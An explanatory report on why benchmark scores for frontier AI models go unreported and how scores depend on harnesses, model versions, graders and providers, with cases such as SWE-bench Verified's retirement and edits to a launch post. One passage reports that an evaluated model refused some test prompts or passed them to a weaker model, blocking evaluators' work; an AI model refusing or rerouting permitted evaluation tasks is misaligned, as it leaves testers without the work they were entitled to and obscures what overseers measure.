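# Unreported benchmark scores for frontier AI models: why they are missing and what can be inferred from them

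## How benchmark scores are produced and published

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers and policymakers use them to track how fast AI is improving. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. But nobody runs every frontier model on every benchmark, and not everyone who runs a test publishes the result. A missing published score is a reporting gap. What a gap might mean depends a good deal on how published scores are produced.

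SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted coding benchmark, has 500 tasks, each taken from a real issue (a bug report or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, describes the procedure in its documentation, *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives the project's code and the text of the issue, then edits the code to resolve it. Software then runs the project's unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The task counts as solved if the tests pass, and the model's score is the share of tasks it solves.

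### The conditions behind a score

That description doesn't specify how to word the instructions, which editing tools to provide or how much text the model may read and write before it has to submit, so Epoch AI had to decide. It cut off network access and deleted the later history of each project so that a model could not look up the human programmer's fix. It also dropped 16 tasks that did not run reliably on its machines. The harness (many sources say "scaffold") is all the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, time limits and retries. In February 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt its harness and test environments and raised the limits, and scores improved significantly when it retested the same models.

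A benchmark score means little unless the reader knows the harness, the exact model version, its reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the grader.

It can be hard to establish which model version a benchmark score belongs to. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Where prompts were passed on, a score published under the name "Fable 5" would have reflected the performance of both models.

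A score also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, as 88.0% with a single attempt and 99.2% when at least one of four attempts must succeed. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are 55.9% and 68.7%.

Scores from different graders can differ by more than that. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written code changes. Maintainers also reject some good human work, so METR adjusted for how often they accepted human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's scores. Maintainers consider the quality of the code as well as whether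 it works, which is all the unit tests check.

The harness alone can change a model's benchmark score, and there is no standard correction for this. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Vats and Golev found smaller differences in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which tested two models in three harnesses on 50 coding tasks. Pass rates differed by only 0 to 8 points between harnesses, although the amount of text a model consumed per solved task varied up to fortyfold.

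Epoch AI found that scores vary even more with the API provider, the company whose servers run the model and return its answers. This matters most for open models, which many companies can host. Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, changing only the provider. GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, according to the chart described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The causes were rejected requests, answers that were cut off, and output limits lower than advertised. Epoch AI marked a question wrong if the request still failed after retries, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores, so the spread is probably wider than it would be in a careful tester's results. Newer models fared worse than established ones,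 which is a problem because testers are most rushed just after a release.

Other choices, such as the prompt and the sampling settings, matter less. When Epoch AI varied them on GPQA Diamond, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. Companies' own scores on this benchmark are also fairly close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI compared announced scores with its own runs for eight developers' models (in one case the announced score came from an outside tester whom the company endorsed) and found every pair within three points. Some gaps are larger, such as for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic put at 65% and Epoch AI at about 55%. GPQA Diamond also needs hardly any harness, so the agreement is weak evidence that scores would match on tests in which a model works with tools for hours.

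Even hardware affects scores in those longer tests. Anthropic ran the same model, harness and tasks with different computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a difference of 6 points between the tightest and most generous settings. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points until the set-ups match.

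Scores differed much more on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, ran Astra in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% in a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, had a large effect in the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, but little effect in the other, where it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

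OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the harness discards reasoning that OpenAI's products keep, and that keeping it and condensing long histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a fair comparison across companies, and it now publishes both results with labels. That seems right, since buyers and researchers may want different things measured. But scores from different harnesses can mislead when they appear side by side. OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for Sol. A footnote discloses the harness for Astra, but Sol's score came from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison, which the outlet had itself repeated,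 to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large gap.

### Who publishes scores, and who pays

A self-reported score is one published by the company that built the model. These scores appear most visibly in the release post, the web page that announces a model. Companies also publish them in system cards, which are long documents about a model's safety and abilities, and in technical reports on how a system works and performs. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published scores for its Fugu system in a technical report. In each case the company pays for the tests and decides which results to publish, so it can engage in selective reporting, choosing results by how good they are.

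Companies tend to show their models at their best. Each score in OpenAI's launch table is the highest achieved at any effort setting, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output from the version it tested. Scores for rivals usually come from public leaderboards, but OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark.

A third-party score comes from someone other than the model's developer, often the benchmark's creators, who keep a leaderboard. Some creators accept and check submitted results, while others run the tests themselves and so decide which models get a score. Running the tests can be expensive. ARC Prize recorded a cost of $26,098 for Astra's best run in the standard harness alone.

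Nobody can calculate an official score on the Remote Labor Index without the cooperation of its creators. Staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark from 240 freelance projects, and they keep 230 of them private to stop them from leaking into training data. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the work that a human professional delivered. Three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the majority decides. Producing the AI's work cost $2.34 per project on average, so grading probably costs more.

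Independent evaluators test models, usually on benchmarks written by others. Epoch AI is funded mainly by grants and donations, with some commissioned work, and prioritizes leading releases from the main companies. It cannot test models that a company keeps for internal use. For benchmarks that are too expensive for it to run, it collects scores from leaderboards and original publications. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* promises that AI providers cannot pay for results or a listing, and says the company usually aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release. CAIS also evaluates models. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS runs all models in one uniform harness, which makes them easier to compare but may not show each model at its best.

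Third-party evaluators sometimes receive money or credits from AI companies. The Decoder notes that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many API providers, donated the credits for part of Epoch AI's provider tests, though Epoch AI kept editorial control.

### The edits to the GPT-6 Astra launch post

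Self-reported scores can also change after publication. OpenAI published its launch post for Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it and then republished it. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for Fortune and found that five metrics had changed by 5:20 p.m. The rate listed for Astra on an internal hallucination test, where lower is better, fell from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. The score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath dropped from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and returned to 87.8% in a later version. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead was twice as large as in the original post while Fable 5.1 was listed at 78%.

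Some edits went the other way, raising two Claude models' scores on HealthBench Professional by between one and two points. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model snapshot, harness and run, and that the fixes gave its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a better score. They also complained that the system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes but wanted companies to state what had changed. OpenAI undid several of the flattering edits, some within about a day, which fits hurried corrections at least as well as deliberate inflation.

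One of the edits shows that two different scores can both be accurate. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an in-house test of writing software exploits from 5.5% to 11.5%, and later restored 5.5%. According to a footnote now in OpenAI's post, a cap of 300 turns had limited the model's performance, and it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

Companies can easily make such corrections visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a dated changelog. One entry corrects the effort level reported for a single score from "max" to "high".

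### Reading a score matrix

To compare many models at once, researchers collect published scores in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. An entry is empty if no one has published that score. The small matrix below uses six of the fourteen benchmarks in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a model it released in November 2026. "Not reported" replaces the dashes in Anthropic's table.

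| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | WANDR (web search) | Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% (extra-high effort) | 74.6% | 89.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 82.1% | 41.3% (high effort) | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% (extra-high effort) | 52.6% | 78.3% (Mythos 5.1) | 68.7% | 17.9% | 65.6% |
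| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 58.7% | 81.3% (without safeguards) | 72.3% | 21.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 42.8% | 68.1% | not reported | not reported | 20.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 41.1% (medium effort) | 64.8% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Scores in the same column can be compared across models as far as the test conditions match, and here they match only in part. The coding column mixes effort levels, and the cybersecurity scores in the two Fable rows belong to Mythos, so a customer who uses Fable with its safeguards on should not expect them. Comparing scores across a row is riskier, because 41.3% on one benchmark and 74.2% on another are percentages of quite different things.

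Published scores can also conflict. Anthropic reports 68.1% for Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, while OpenAI's own launch table lists 64.6%. Anyone building a larger matrix has to choose one score or include both with their test conditions. A matrix can also have fewer gaps because it combines scores from different models. In *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos*, Singh compiled a newspaper table with one column that has no gaps but mixes scores from Claude Mythos, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

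An empty entry means that no score was found, not that the score was zero or that nobody ran the test. In Anthropic's full table, ten of the seventy cells are empty, all of them in the columns for rivals' models. A score missing from one company's table may have been published elsewhere. OpenAI's launch table has no score for Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, but TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70, against 67 for Astra. A dash in a release table therefore becomes an empty entry in the matrix only if a search of the other channels finds no score.

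## Kinds of reporting gap and how common they are

### From one entry to a whole column

The smallest reporting gap is a single empty entry, where one model lacks a score on a benchmark that other current models have scores on. A lapsed benchmark is a larger gap. It has scores for earlier frontier models but none for current ones, so its column in a score matrix has entries only for older or weaker models.

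MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions from 2020, seems to have lapsed, or nearly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared Indian models with four leading models of August 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. It found no scores for any of the four on MMLU, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems), HumanEval or MBPP (both short programming tasks). Four models are a small sample, and someone may still run MMLU on another, so a benchmark can only be called lapsed for a particular list of models on a particular date.

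Developers usually report scores on a benchmark less often before they stop reporting them altogether. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only four of the models had a HumanEval score, ten had a score on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics word problems), and 61 had a score on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition). These counts include both frontier and lesser models, so they don't show when a frontier model last had a reported HumanEval score.

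Other benchmarks never get a score from any frontier developer. Nobody can count them reliably because there is no central record of which benchmarks people use (*Benchmark of Benchmarks*, 2026). For AI safety, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 benchmarks. Only seven are in its "popular" tier, and 137 have stale code repositories. Popularity is a rough proxy for developers' use of a benchmark, since a developer may well use an obscure test.

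A benchmark that developers ignore can still have frontier scores, because its creators often test a few models themselves. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed 14 new benchmarks on 24 May. One of them, NanoGPT-Bench, tests whether coding agents can recover five months of human progress in speeding up AI training. It had results for two models, and the better one, Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 9.3% of that progress. CursorBench 3.1, which tests coding, and SMDD-Bench, which tests drug design, each had results for seven models. If nobody tests the next generation of models on it, such a benchmark can fall out of use without any frontier developer having adopted it.

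### Five histories behind an empty entry

An empty entry looks the same whatever led to it. At least five histories are worth separating, because they leave different traces.

A score may be missing because nobody ran the test. Outsiders can rarely prove this, but knowing who has access to the tasks sometimes helps. Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, a large public collection of scores, includes Expert-SWE, a coding benchmark that OpenAI keeps for internal use. If a rival's model has no score on it, only OpenAI could have run the test. Most of the Remote Labor Index's projects are also private, so the team that holds them knows which models it has graded. With a public benchmark, anyone who can use the model may have run it privately, and running it now would not reveal whether someone had already done so.

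A score may be missing because someone ran the test and withheld the result. Developers run more tests than they publish. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) points out that a developer repeats the same benchmarks throughout a model's development to compare versions and choose one for release. Withholding is therefore common, but this doesn't establish that any particular missing score was withheld. The best evidence is a score published later. Companies often list an older model's score for comparison when they release a new one, which proves that someone eventually ran the test, though possibly only for that comparison. If a company reported a benchmark for the models before and after a given model, it probably ran the benchmark on that model too.

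A tester may also have run the benchmark and discarded the result as invalid. The evidence for this is an explanation from the tester, such as the reports that Claude Fable 5 had refused some test prompts. Sometimes the problem is errors in the benchmark itself. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest. Epoch AI rescales the old scores to account for these errors when it calculates its index of model capabilities, and ignores them if a model also has a score on the second version. A stricter collector could delete the old scores and leave those entries empty.

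Conversely, a failed run is sometimes recorded as a score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers one by one with those published by HELM, a long-running evaluation project. On one reasoning test, HELM's record for a Pythia model contained only empty answers with scores of zero, while the rerun produced real answers and low scores above zero. The published zeros probably came from a fault in serving the model, which readers could not have detected from the overall score alone.

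In other cases the score exists under another version or setting. Microsoft lists LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, under its plain name and again as v5 and v6, so a model with a score on v6 can have an empty entry for v5. It also lists Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0 separately, and has two entries for the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, one of them for runs in which the model discards its earlier context. Searching for similar names and reading the footnotes can uncover these scores. Whether to count the entry as filled then depends on how similar the tests are. Scores can differ even under the same benchmark name. Batzner and colleagues cite published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for an older model, LLaMA 65B, from different harnesses. Different tests can also share a name. Agarwal and Jain found two evaluations of Indian-language ability that are both called Sanskriti.

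Finally, the person looking may have missed a public score. Batzner and colleagues collected results from leaderboards, papers, blog posts and log files, and counted 31 different formats. Academic papers are a common source and a particularly difficult one, because software can't easily extract scores from them. A missed score is the only kind of gap that anyone can test for, by searching again in more places. A record of where and when the first person looked makes this easier.

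### A hard case: publicly funded Indian models

These traces often fail, as in the study of Indian models. India's government supports 12 organisations that are developing AI models. Agarwal and Jain, who work at an Indian government agency, looked for published scores in eight areas, from coding to cybersecurity, and found none for ten of the 12. That count depended on which areas they surveyed, because one of the ten, Gnani AI, had published a score of 37.99% in an area they didn't cover, function calling (how well a model calls other software).

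Agarwal and Jain use "not reported" for every score they could not find. They explain that the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without disclosing the result, or may have left it out for strategic reasons. The test may also not apply to the model. For instance, Avataar AI's model Varya generates video, so a test of video understanding would be meaningless for it. Only this last possibility is easy to recognise from outside. For the others, they conclude that they cannot tell from the public record which one applies. Outsiders may not be able to settle the matter by running the test themselves, because some of the organisations may not have released a model.

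Scores are missing for both Indian and frontier models. The tables that Agarwal and Jain compiled for seven of the areas cover 30 benchmarks, and Indian models have a score on nine of them. Four of those nine (MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP) have no score for any of the four frontier models, which leaves five benchmarks where the two groups can be compared. The best frontier model is ahead on all five, by about 10 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and by more than 50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Agarwal and Jain are right that nothing can be inferred about Indian models' abilities from the 21 benchmarks where they have no score. But the available scores suggest that Indian models do lag, at least those from Sarvam AI, whose models account for all five of the Indian scores compared here.

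Researchers can also remove gaps from a table by changing the benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain originally picked VideoMMMU and MVBench for video understanding, but found no published results on them for the models they were comparing. They switched to two other benchmarks on which Kimi K3 had scores, and they disclose the switch. Without that disclosure, readers would have seen fewer gaps and not known about the two dropped benchmarks.

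### How much of the score matrix is empty

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, two researchers at Microsoft, needed a large matrix of benchmark scores to test a method for predicting its missing entries. They started with a few prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected scores from each model's release post, system card, technical report and page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These documents usually include competitors' scores, so the researchers did the same for every newly mentioned model until no new ones appeared. Then they searched a fixed list of leaderboards for scores that the developers had not published.

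They resolved disagreements between sources by preferring the release post, then the system card, then leaderboards. They also chose one standard setting per model, usually the one the developer emphasised. By May 2026 they had 4,493 scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, or 7.6% of the 59,408 possible entries.

Most of their analysis uses a smaller matrix. They merged near-duplicates, then repeatedly dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight until all the rest met both limits. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of entries filled. The table includes a stricter filter they also tried and an update from August.

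| Version of the matrix | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Entries filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, everything collected | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| May 2026, at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| May 2026, at least 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |
| August 2026, everything collected | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% |
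| August 2026, at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |

The fill rate depends heavily on the filter, so a figure like 23.3% means little unless the filter is also given. Stricter filtering does not produce a large, well-filled set of scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos required 20 scores per model and 16 per benchmark, no models or benchmarks were left. The largest blocks without gaps covered 42 models on four benchmarks, or six models on 13.

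The drop from 7.6% to 4.3% between May and August could have happened without developers becoming more secretive. The number of scores almost doubled, but the number of benchmarks more than doubled, and a wider search tends to find rare benchmarks with only a few scores each. Many of these benchmarks have scores from only one developer. For example, the only source Microsoft cites for SWE-Evo, AetherCode and several other benchmarks is a model card from the Chinese company ByteDance.

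The filled entries are concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks. Most are in mathematics, coding, knowledge and agentic tasks (those in which a model uses tools over many steps). Five developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek) account for 63 of the 84 models. Recent models make up most of the data, and developers often report them on different benchmarks from those used for older models. As a result, models from different generations, like those from different companies, often lack scores on the same benchmarks.

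It's less clear who produced the scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write in describing their data collection that roughly half came from outside the model's developer. In their chart of the filtered matrix, the outside share is only about one in five. The two figures may describe different stages of the filtering. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which uses a separate collection of scores for 34 models, also describes frontier scores as mostly self-reported.

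The 7.6% figure could misstate how much is missing for frontier models in either direction. It is too low in that the matrix includes small and old models, such as Gemma 3 1B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which few people would now want to test on a difficult new benchmark. It is too high in that a benchmark enters the matrix only once someone has published a score on it for one of the models, so benchmarks that no frontier developer adopted are mostly absent, along with their empty entries.

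A broader collection by Batzner and colleagues is missing an even larger share of scores. By May 2026, it held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Even if every result were for a different model-benchmark pair, the collection would cover only about 0.4% of the possible pairs. Attention is concentrated here too, since five companies built 23 of the 24 AI systems with the most results.

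### Benchmarks in launch announcements

A score matrix combines many kinds of source, whereas *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers only launch announcements. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, was compiled by hand and contains the 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 releases from 2025. The releases came from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For 27 of the releases, the announcement mentioned no benchmarks.

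Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most common, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases analysed. The share falls quickly after that, to 24.5% for the tenth most common benchmark and 16.0% for the fifteenth. So a reader who looks for a well-known benchmark in two announcements will usually find at least one score missing.

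Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways, which makes scores harder to find. Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements featuring LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding benchmark. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all listed it under reasoning.

Baack and colleagues studied how developers advertise their models to the public, so they excluded model cards, technical documentation and research papers. A benchmark absent from their dataset may still have a score in one of those sources or on a leaderboard. Their percentages therefore describe what developers choose to highlight, and overstate how much is unpublished.

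Longer documents contain more scores, but the pattern is similar. Zhu and colleagues found 416 candidate benchmarks in the technical reports they studied. They removed those with scores for fewer than three models and, after some further checks, kept 158. Among the benchmarks they list, AIME 2025 again had the most scores, covering 61 of the 117 models (52%). The two studies cover different models and periods, so the difference between 46.8% and 52% doesn't measure what announcements omit.

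### How long benchmarks wait for a frontier score

No published study seems to have measured how long it takes a new benchmark to get its first score from a frontier model. Some benchmarks have one at publication because their creators test a leading model beforehand. Developers probably take longer to adopt a benchmark. Of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in announcements from 2025, 28.1% had come out that same year and another 31.6% in 2024, so developers can evidently adopt a new benchmark within months.

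But those figures include only benchmarks that developers adopted. They leave out any not yet adopted by the end of 2025, so the typical wait must be longer than the figures suggest, and some benchmarks will never be adopted. A proper measurement would follow every benchmark published in a given period, including those that never get a score.

There is more evidence on the reverse delay, between a model's release and its first independent test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* puts it at weeks to months. Academic papers take longer. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications and found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old at publication. The sample was hand-picked, so it may not represent the wider literature.

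*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a far larger sample of 18,574 papers, dated from 2022 to April 2026, that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It could place the models on Epoch AI's capability index for about two thirds of these papers. In the median paper, the models were 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The distance grew by about four points a year. So academic researchers often report no scores for current frontier models, even when they publish new results on a task.

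The size of that lag is uncertain. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers available in full text state them. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median distance was only 3.52 points.

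## Why benchmarks go unreported

Developers and independent testers leave benchmarks unreported for at least ten reasons, and a weak result is only one of them. The reason affects what the missing score is likely to be. If a company dropped a benchmark because its models were already scoring near the maximum, the missing score is probably high. If the company hid an embarrassing result, the score is low, and if an outside tester ran out of money, it could be anything. Companies seldom explain a gap, and a gap can have several causes, so the best evidence comes from the few cases where someone gave a reason.

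### Saturation and the case of Cybench

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum score that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Another near-perfect score is of little use to customers or researchers, so developers use the space in their tables for harder benchmarks. A score missing for this reason would almost certainly be high.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual design for a reasoning benchmark is obsolete. That design uses text-only questions that have easily graded answers and that human experts can solve in several hours. The paper's main example is GPQA, a set of science questions. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* cites a study by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks showed saturation.

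Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, looks likely to disappear from reports for the same reason. It consists of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges, omitting five because of infrastructure limits, and gave the model ten attempts at each. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt. Anthropic wrote that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models and that the company was considering whether to keep reporting such challenges.

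Developers may keep reporting a benchmark after it is saturated. According to AI World, Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 but still published a Cybench score for the later Mythos Preview. The summary of cyber results in Anthropic's subsequent card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names four other tests but not Cybench. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic may stop reporting the benchmark, since a summary need not list every test.

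Anthropic had a good reason to look for harder tests. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so they didn't show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In one of Anthropic's newer tests, the model is given 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147 and must turn one into a working attack, with five attempts per category. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) continues this work at Anthropic.

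A replacement benchmark can create new gaps. Anthropic built the Firefox test itself and compared only Claude models on it, so rival models had no scores at first. Even Claude scores can be missing. A table in R&D World lists Opus 4.6's Cybench result as not released, although the accompanying article mentions that Anthropic had tested the model on Cybench.

### Faults and leaked answers: SWE-bench Verified

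A developer may also stop reporting a benchmark because it no longer trusts the scores. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created and later stopped reporting. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained vague task descriptions and tests that rejected correct fixes. To create the Verified version in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

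By February 2026, progress on those 500 had slowed, with the best published score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's answer to whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It also says that OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark and wants other developers to do the same.

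For the audit, OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every issue they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that the task description never mentions. One task from the Python tool Pylint fails any solution that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't give. In another 26, the tests check for functionality beyond what is described. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the described bug fails. The remaining seven had other problems.

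OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not the fault rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. A small check by METR points to a lower figure. Project maintainers reviewed 31 code changes covering 27 issues and found only one issue (3.7%) on which the automated tests had rejected a valid change. The two results can both be right, because a badly written test doesn't reject every valid solution and 27 issues are too few to settle the rate.

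OpenAI's second complaint was that the answers had leaked into training data. The tasks come from popular open-source projects, so training data can include both the bug reports and the human fixes. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions and might have leaked them, so for the strongest cases OpenAI used another model to verify that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

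Unfair tests lower a model's score, and leaked answers raise it. The two problems also interact, because a model that has memorized the human-written fix can pass a test that is unfair to other models. OpenAI first grew suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A missing score on a benchmark with both problems could therefore be higher or lower than the model's coding ability warrants.

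### The empty entry for GPT-5.4

Six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Mythos Preview. Its table gave 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a dash for GPT-5.4.

The dash for GPT-5.4 is consistent with OpenAI's new policy, under which the score would be missing whether the model did well or badly. Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their system cards or from leaderboards, and OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Anthropic could have tested GPT-5.4 itself, as it did on a modified version of Terminal-Bench, so the score is missing because of choices both companies made.

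A SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.4 apparently existed despite the dash, because *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* calculates a statistic for the model that requires one. If the calculation for GPT-5.4's highest effort setting used the GPQA Diamond score of 92.8% that Anthropic lists, the SWE-bench Verified score was about 79%. That is plausible, because GPT-5.4's published score on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro, 57.7%, was slightly above those of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 points below that of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 was probably level with the other leading public models on SWE-bench Verified and well behind Mythos Preview.

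Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9% in February, so OpenAI gave up a benchmark on which a rival led. That is a fair reason to read the audit closely, but not to dismiss it, because anyone can check its worked examples against the public tasks.

It is harder to say whether the 93.9% score proves OpenAI wrong. OpenAI had described the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human. Mythos Preview failed only 6.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 problems in an average run. Even if all of those were among the 82 faulty problems, it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. The faults therefore did not impose the hard ceiling somewhere in the 80s that outsiders had naturally assumed. One commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had expected the benchmark to top out well below 100% and had not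 been sure that 93.9% was possible. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News that the benchmark was now saturated, but that developers who had not reached 93.9% still had room to improve.

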